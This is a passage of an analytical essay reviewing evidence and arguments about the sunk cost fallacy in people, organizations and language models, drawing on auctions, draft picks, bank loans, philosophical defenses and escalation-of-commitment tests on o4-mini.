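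The essay's broadest evidence on harm is a small correlation, 0.13, between honoring sunk costs and bad outcomes in life. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of the half of the population more prone to honoring sunk costs would have worse than average outcomes, compared with 46 percent of the other half. Unreliable questions make correlations look smaller than they are. If the questions behind this figure had a reliability of 0.57, the best that Białek and Biesiada obtained, the true correlation would be about 0.17. But honoring sunk costs might not be the cause of the bad outcomes, so the figure is consistent with either no harm or a modest amount.

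Field research since 2012 has produced stronger evidence of harm. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (2016), Ned Augenblick studied about 166,000 online auctions in which each bid carried a fee that the bidder could not get back. A bid raised the price slightly, and the last bidder won the right to buy the item at that price. If the item is worth v, the price is p and the fee is c, a bid breaks even when the chance that nobody outbids it is

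c / (v − p)

With a fee of 75 cents and a possible gain of $100, that chance is 0.75 percent. If bidders had judged their chances correctly and ignored sunk costs, the auctioneer should have made no profit on average, but its margins exceeded 50 percent. Augenblick found that bidders tended to keep bidding when the odds no longer justified it, as his model of the sunk cost fallacy predicted, and that they learned to stop only slowly.

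They may have kept bidding for other reasons, and Platt, Price and Tappen (2013) argued that a taste for gambling could explain much of the behavior in such auctions. But the losses are hard to describe as small or imaginary, and the format is well suited to exploiting a sunk cost effect because every losing bid adds to what the bidder has already spent.

Teck-Hua Ho, Ivan Png and Sadat Reza (2018) found a milder case in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars*. In Singapore, taxes and permits make up much of the price of a new car, and owners cannot recover all of that money. Owners with larger sunk costs drove more, though the difference faded with time, as it had among the theatergoers. The extra driving used fuel and added to traffic, but it probably cost each owner only a modest amount. Gwern's claim that there is little evidence of harm to individuals was more defensible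 in 2012 than it is now, although these studies don't show that the harm is common.

### Basketball teams, governments and banks

Gwern's essay also discusses professional basketball, where teams choose new players in an annual draft. Barry Staw and Ha Hoang (1995) found that teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after allowing for how well they played. Gwern thought the effect small. A reader objected that an extra 10 to 20 minutes a game because of sunk costs would be enormous, since stars play only about 25 minutes more than backups. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015) later compared players drafted just before and just after important cutoffs and found no such advantage. Coaches may have used draft position as evidence of talent that a player's statistics had not yet shown.

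The motives of governments are even harder to interpret. A French reader told Gwern that the Concorde had always been meant to advertise French engineering and stimulate research, not to make a profit. Gwern called these "transparent rationalizations" and replied that a government that wants research should buy research. Britain also had a legal reason to continue, because its 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause. When a new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, it risked having to pay damages, which would have been a future cost rather than a sunk one.

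Arkes and Blumer quote two senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981 by arguing that stopping would waste the money already spent. They acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but think their choice of this argument is telling. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to start building plants before opponents noticed, because after that "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but the plan could work even on a government that ignored sunk costs, because finishing a nearly complete plant may cost less than the plant is worth.

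The essay also argues that organizations persist because they spread responsibility among many people. A reader pointed out that the essay's source for this, a 1991 paper by Glen Whyte, actually found that spreading responsibility reduced the effect of sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer's studies also support Whyte's finding. The share of students who wanted to finish the radar-proof plane fell from 85 to 64 percent when the question was about someone else's company. The error weakens this explanation, but not Gwern's argument that officials persist because it serves their own interests.

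His doubts about remedies rest partly on a study of a bank by McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002). To stop staff from throwing good money after bad, the bank monitored risky loans more closely and sometimes moved them to a different officer. Loan officers responded by understating the risk of their loans. So a safeguard can backfire when the people it targets control the information that triggers it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) had more encouraging results from 132 California banks, where a change of senior executives tended to precede the recognition of bad loans. New executives had less reason to defend their predecessors' decisions. Since taxpayers, depositors and shareholders pay for such mistakes, ignoring organizations makes honoring sunk costs look less harmful than it is.

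### Carelessness

Some evidence supports Gwern's claim that much of what people call sunk cost is carelessness. Like Arkes and Blumer, Roth and colleagues found no significant benefit from familiarity with economics, perhaps because people who know the rule about ignoring sunk costs don't think to apply it. Prompting people can help. Northcraft and Neale (1986) found that people were less inclined to continue with a failing project when someone spelled out what else they could do with the money. Ronayne and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an appealing first answer, were less likely to honor sunk costs. Białek and Biesiada found this link less consistently, for only one question in each of their experiments.

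However, people who had to keep clicking a button in Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish's video task showed no sunk cost effect. If inattention fully explained the effect, the distraction of clicking should have made it stronger.

Chip Heath (1995) found that people tended to overspend on failing investments only when they had not set a budget or could not easily track what they had spent. This fits Gwern's account, but Heath also found that tracking spending against a budget could lead people to quit too soon. Those who had used up their budget often refused to spend more even when the next payment would have earned more than it cost.

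## When a rational agent should give weight to past costs

Heath's subjects, who quit because they had used up a budget, based their decision on past spending just as much as people who persist to avoid waste. But an agent that cares only about the future can have good reasons to consider what it has spent. The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that such reasons are common, because past spending provides information, affects reputations and uses up money and time. Most of these reasons are compatible with the sunk cost rule, though some philosophers reject the rule.

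### Boxes, wells and budgets

Suppose a $5 prize is in one of ten closed boxes, and opening a box costs $1. An agent that searches until it finds the prize will open (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 boxes on average, paying $5.50 for a $5 prize. Planning to give up after a few boxes doesn't help, so the agent should not start. But if it has started anyway and found the first two boxes empty, the expected cost of finding the prize in the remaining eight is $4.50. Continuing is now worth 50 cents on average, so the agent should continue even though it should not have started.

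This happens because the chance that the next box holds the prize has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 8. The $2 matters only because spending it ruled out two boxes. A stranger who found those boxes already open and empty should also continue, despite having spent nothing.

The next box is still a bad buy on its own, since it costs $1 and returns 62.5 cents on average. Continuing is worthwhile because each empty box makes the remaining ones more promising. An observer who compared only the next dollar with its immediate return would wrongly accuse the searcher of the sunk cost fallacy. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) describe a similar model by McAfee and colleagues, in which a large investment in an unfinished project can be a sign that little remains to be spent.

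In other projects, failure is a reason to stop. Suppose a field has a 50 percent chance of containing oil, and each well has a 50 percent chance of striking any oil that is there. The first well has a 25 percent chance of success. After two dry wells, the chance for the next is 10 percent, and after four it is about 3 percent. Baliga and Ely cite a 1990 survey in which petroleum geologists were less willing to continue a project the more dry wells it had produced. They present this as a reversal of the usual sunk cost effect. But geologists who ignored the money already spent would have answered the same way, because each dry well makes it less likely that the field contains oil.

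It can also be worth paying to keep a project going when finishing it immediately would be a mistake. Suppose finishing costs $10 and the result is equally likely to be worth $18 or nothing. Finishing now would lose $1 on average. But if the owner can spend $2 to keep the project going until its value becomes clear, they can finish only if the result is worth $18. That gives them a 50 percent chance of an $8 gain, which is worth $4 on average, or $2 after subtracting the cost of waiting. Someone who would first have to spend $3 to reach this stage should not begin, but an owner who has already spent it should continue.

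Budgets can have a similar effect. Someone who started with $100 and has put $60 into one project cannot switch to a better one that costs $50, so finishing the first may now be the best use of the remaining $40. None of these choices violates the sunk cost rule.

### Reputation and commitment

Past spending can also matter because other people see whether an agent sticks with a decision. McAfee and colleagues model an agent who loses reputation by reversing course. Suppose that finishing a project would lose a company $1 million, but abandoning it would expose a bad decision and cost the manager a $50,000 bonus. Finishing benefits the manager at the company's expense, and it doesn't violate the sunk cost rule, because the bonus is still to come.

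People may also reward persistence directly. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* (Howard, Sehl and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people put more trust in those who honor sunk costs.

A reader of *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?* suggested that competitors could also benefit from giving weight to past costs. If two companies have each spent heavily on developing similar digital cameras and ignore that spending, they may cut prices until neither can recover it. If both refuse to go below a price that covers development, both do better, at their customers' expense. Baliga and Ely cite some experimental support for this. Competing sellers who had paid to enter a market factored that cost into their prices to some extent, but monopolists did not, which suggests a strategic motive.

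But each company would do better still by undercutting a rival that held its price, so honoring sunk costs helps only if each expects the other to do it, or to retaliate. Some agents couldn't rely on such expectations. Howard and colleagues asked people which of two identical rocks various characters would keep, the one that had been easy to get or the one that had been hard to get. People expected human adults to favor the hard-won rock more than any other character would. They expected robots to favor it in one experiment but not in another.

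A person can also try to bind a future self. Someone might buy an expensive gym membership, hoping that not wanting to waste the money will give them a reason to exercise. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this kind of case to argue that honoring sunk costs can be rational. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody notes David Ramsay Steele's criticism that if a tendency is useful, that is a reason to have it, which is different from a reason to act on it on a particular evening. Someone who knows that exercise is worthwhile already has a reason to go to the gym, whatever the membership cost.

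### Repairs for bounded agents

Gwern once suggested imagining a simple AI that avoids the sunk cost fallacy by constantly switching tasks. Suppose its projects take 5 hours and pay $200, or $40 an hour, but new ones always seem to pay twice what they do. After 2 hours, its current project will pay $200 for 3 more hours, or $67 an hour. A new one seems to offer $400 for 5 hours, or $80 an hour, so the AI switches. If a new project turns up every 2 hours, it never finishes anything and earns nothing.

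Each switch is consistent with the sunk cost rule, yet a program that never abandoned a project would earn $40 an hour. Giving some weight to the hours already spent would therefore help. But the mistake is in the estimates, so it would be better to halve the apparent value of new projects. The program would then compare $67 an hour for finishing its current project with $40 for starting a new one, and stay. If a project truly worth $500 came along, it would compare $67 with $100 and switch, whereas a program that never abandoned a project would miss the opportunity.

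Persistence also corrects an agent's errors only when those errors favor new projects. Arkes and Blumer's students erred in the opposite direction, because they were more optimistic about the radar-proof plane when they had already spent money on it. People who persisted and failed are less likely to have their stories told, which weakens a LessWrong reader's defense of persistence, that nearly every success story is about someone who persisted.

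Persistence might also help agents learn what their projects are worth, an idea Gwern took from Felix Hoeffler in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*. Hoeffler wanted to explain a difference between humans and animals, but the newer animal experiments cast doubt on that difference, and learning does not explain the blizzard case. An agent that valued learning correctly would already count it as a future benefit, so a rule of persistence is useful only to agents that tend to undervalue learning.

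Baliga and Ely argue that people weigh past costs because they forget why they started. In their model, an investor estimates a project's value, X, pays c₁ to start it, and later learns the cost of finishing, c₂. An investor who remembers X should finish if c₂ is no more than X, whatever c₁ was. An investor who has forgotten X can use c₁ as a clue to it, because a high starting cost would have been worth paying only for a valuable project.

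For example, suppose that the project's value X and the cost of finishing it c₂ are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and that the investor knows in advance that X will be forgotten. If starting costs 35 cents, the investor should start only projects worth at least $4. These are worth $7 on average, so after forgetting X, the investor should pay up to $7 to finish. If starting costs $3.15, the investor should start only projects worth at least $8. These are worth $9 on average, so the investor should pay up to $9 to finish. If finishing costs $8, the investor should therefore finish a project that cost $3.15 to start but abandon one that cost 35 cents.

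This could happen in organizations whenever the people who knew the reasons leave. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, he continued his predecessor's restructuring plan, and Baliga and Ely suggest he treated the plan as evidence of information he did not have.

A high starting cost can also be a reason to quit, if projects that are expensive to start tend to be expensive to run. In Baliga and Ely's experiment, the two costs were unrelated. When participants could see all the relevant information, they tended to quit projects that had been expensive to start. When they had to remember a project's value, they were roughly 20 to 30 percent more likely to finish if the starting cost had been high. This reversal supports the theory, but it does not directly explain why people with full information made any mistake. Baliga and Ely suggest that they were applying a rule of thumb learned from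 projects with cost overruns. Keeping a written record of the original reasons for a project would be a better remedy for forgetting than either bias.

### Redeeming the past

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that people can reasonably want their past sacrifices to help achieve the goal they were made for. Someone might want to win a war partly so that the soldiers already killed will not have died in vain. Kelly's argument directly challenges the sunk cost rule because, on his view, the past can matter in itself.

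Winning a war cannot benefit the soldiers who died in it, but few people would call it irrational to keep a promise to the dead, which cannot benefit them either. But each new death adds to what the survivors want to redeem, so the reason to continue gets stronger as the war goes worse. Kelly's argument implies that someone who gives this reason some weight is not simply miscalculating, though it does not require the reason to outweigh the lives still at risk.

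Doody thinks this explanation misses some cases. Someone may buy a $100 opera ticket just for the option of going, then feel pressure to go despite preferring to stay home. They never firmly planned to attend, so they have no original goal to redeem.

In another of Doody's examples, someone tries to get change for a $1,000 bill at the opera's ticket booth and accidentally gets nine $100 bills and a ticket. This person has also lost $100, but Doody would feel no pressure to attend the opera. Someone who had rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip would also feel no pressure to wear it in the sunshine.

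His explanation is that people want to hide what he calls diachronic misfortune, which happens when a series of choices turns out worse than another they could have made. Staying home after buying the ticket would reveal that the purchase was a mistake, so the ticket holder goes, and nobody else can tell that they would rather be at home. Wearing the raincoat hides nothing, because everybody can see that it isn't raining. The person with the accidental ticket never chose to buy it, so they have no mistake to hide.

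Doody argues that the desire for a flattering story about oneself is reasonable because people want teammates who are predictable and make good decisions. In his account, those who cared about appearing reliable did better, and people came to want such a story for its own sake. He compares this desire to a taste for sweetness. That taste may have evolved because sugar provides energy, but people who have it can still reasonably enjoy an artificial sweetener.

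Doody considers the objection that this does not count as honoring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would make sense to go to the opera, but only to avoid the explosion. Attending to protect one's reputation likewise serves a future goal. The objection works when there is an audience, but without one Doody has to rely on the desire for a good story itself. His argument, like Kelly's, then depends on allowing people to care about the past for its own sake.

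The evolutionary explanation does not show whether anyone should act on that desire. A person with diabetes has good reason to resist a natural taste for sugar, and a company has good reason to discourage managers from hiding failed projects. Doody also cited the apparent absence of the effect in animals as support for his theory, but newer experiments have weakened that support.

### Idealized agents

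A commenter told Gwern that an AI would have no need for a sunk cost effect because it would simply maximize expected utility. Suppose, for example, that an AI is 2 hours into a 5-hour task that pays $200 when it finds another 5-hour task that pays $300. Finishing the first task pays $67 an hour for the three remaining hours and switching pays $60 an hour, so the AI should finish. Gwern replied that there is a great deal of complexity in "simply maximize expected utility". More data, more computation or a longer horizon can always make a simple program work, but real agents have limited amounts of each.

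The example supports Gwern's point. If the second offer is about to expire and the first task can wait, the AI should switch, because it can then complete both. Comparing hourly rates leaves this out, but an idealized agent would take it into account, so the commenter is right that such an agent needs no extra push to persist.

Doody doubts that even ideally rational agents would do best by protecting their reputations only when they expected others to notice. They would sometimes guess wrong, and a community where everyone did this might cooperate less well. This is a plausible reason to want a community to share a norm, but it doesn't show that each agent benefits from following the norm when nobody is watching.

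AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by evaluating the current position and its possible futures. Earlier Go programs usually chose moves the same way but lost to the best human players, as a LessWrong reader pointed out in 2012. Those losses seemed to offer some evidence against always starting afresh from the present, but the programs needed to evaluate possible futures more accurately, not give more weight to their past moves.

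Gwern's parallel with discounting is more challenging. A simple example shows how uncertainty about interest rates can undermine the advice to discount at a constant rate. Suppose the rate will be either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal probability. The present value of $1 in t years is then

(e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.07t)) / 2

This is equivalent to a rate of about 4 percent over one year, but only 1.7 percent a year over a century. After a century, the money would be worth almost nothing at the higher rate, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the lower one. Farmer and Geanakoplos assumed that rates fluctuate at random, but their discount curve flattens for a similar reason.

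An agent that discounts in this way changes its valuations when it learns more about interest rates, so it is not making the mistake of Ainslie's seller of winter coats, whose preferences reverse every year without the seller learning anything. The parallel with the boxes is therefore good, because in both cases uncertainty justifies behavior that looks irrational in a simpler model. But the parallel gives no general reason to persist, since uncertainty about long-term interest rates lowers the appropriate discount rate for the distant future, while uncertainty about a project can favor either persisting or quitting. Uncertainty about rates over decades also would not justify someone's impatience from one day to the next.

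### Tests on language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they might reproduce the sunk cost effect. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials based on a classic experiment about escalation of commitment. Newer models have since overtaken o4-mini.

In the first 2,000 trials, the model played a financial executive dividing $20 million between two divisions, one of which had received $10 million five years earlier. The model had made that earlier investment itself in half the trials, and a predecessor had made it in the rest. When the chosen division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first investment and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. When the division had done well, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. In the original experiment, people invested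 most in a failing division when they were responsible for choosing it. The model gave a failing division slightly less when it was responsible.

In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president. When a division was failing, the model never endorsed reinvesting in it, but endorsed moving the money to the other division in only 12.6 percent of trials. After good results, it endorsed reinvesting in 5.6 percent of trials and moving the money in 85.8 percent. The model showed little tendency to stick with past investments, but its advice wasn't obviously good.

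The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the investment. They escalated in 99.2 percent of trials when they were equals, compared with 46.2 percent when one made the decision and the other only advised. Since this comparison varied the relationship between the models, it doesn't isolate the effect of past spending. Two equals might have been quicker to agree.

The most dramatic result came from 2,000 trials in which the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. It gave that division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget. But the prompt said that the executive's stock options depended on the division, that his job and reputation were at risk, and that he faced a divorce and a child's college tuition. The model may have inferred that the executive would try to protect his own future. That would be bad for the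 company, but it isn't necessarily the sunk cost fallacy.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave three language models pairs of questions, one with a detail meant to trigger a bias and one without it. For a group of four judgment biases, including sunk cost and anchoring, adding the detail shifted average answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. These averages cover the whole group, so they do not show how much sunk costs contributed. Prompts intended to reduce the biases made the models' judgments slightly less accurate.

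Even if a model clearly responds to past spending, it could be making a sensible inference. A prompt about a half-finished project may not explain why the project began, which leaves the model in much the same position as Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor. Unless the prompt gives the project's value, a large past investment is some evidence that someone thought it worthwhile. A better test would state the chance of success, the remaining cost and the eventual payoff, then vary only the amount already spent. If the model still persisted more after larger investments, forgotten reasons would be a much less convincing explanation.
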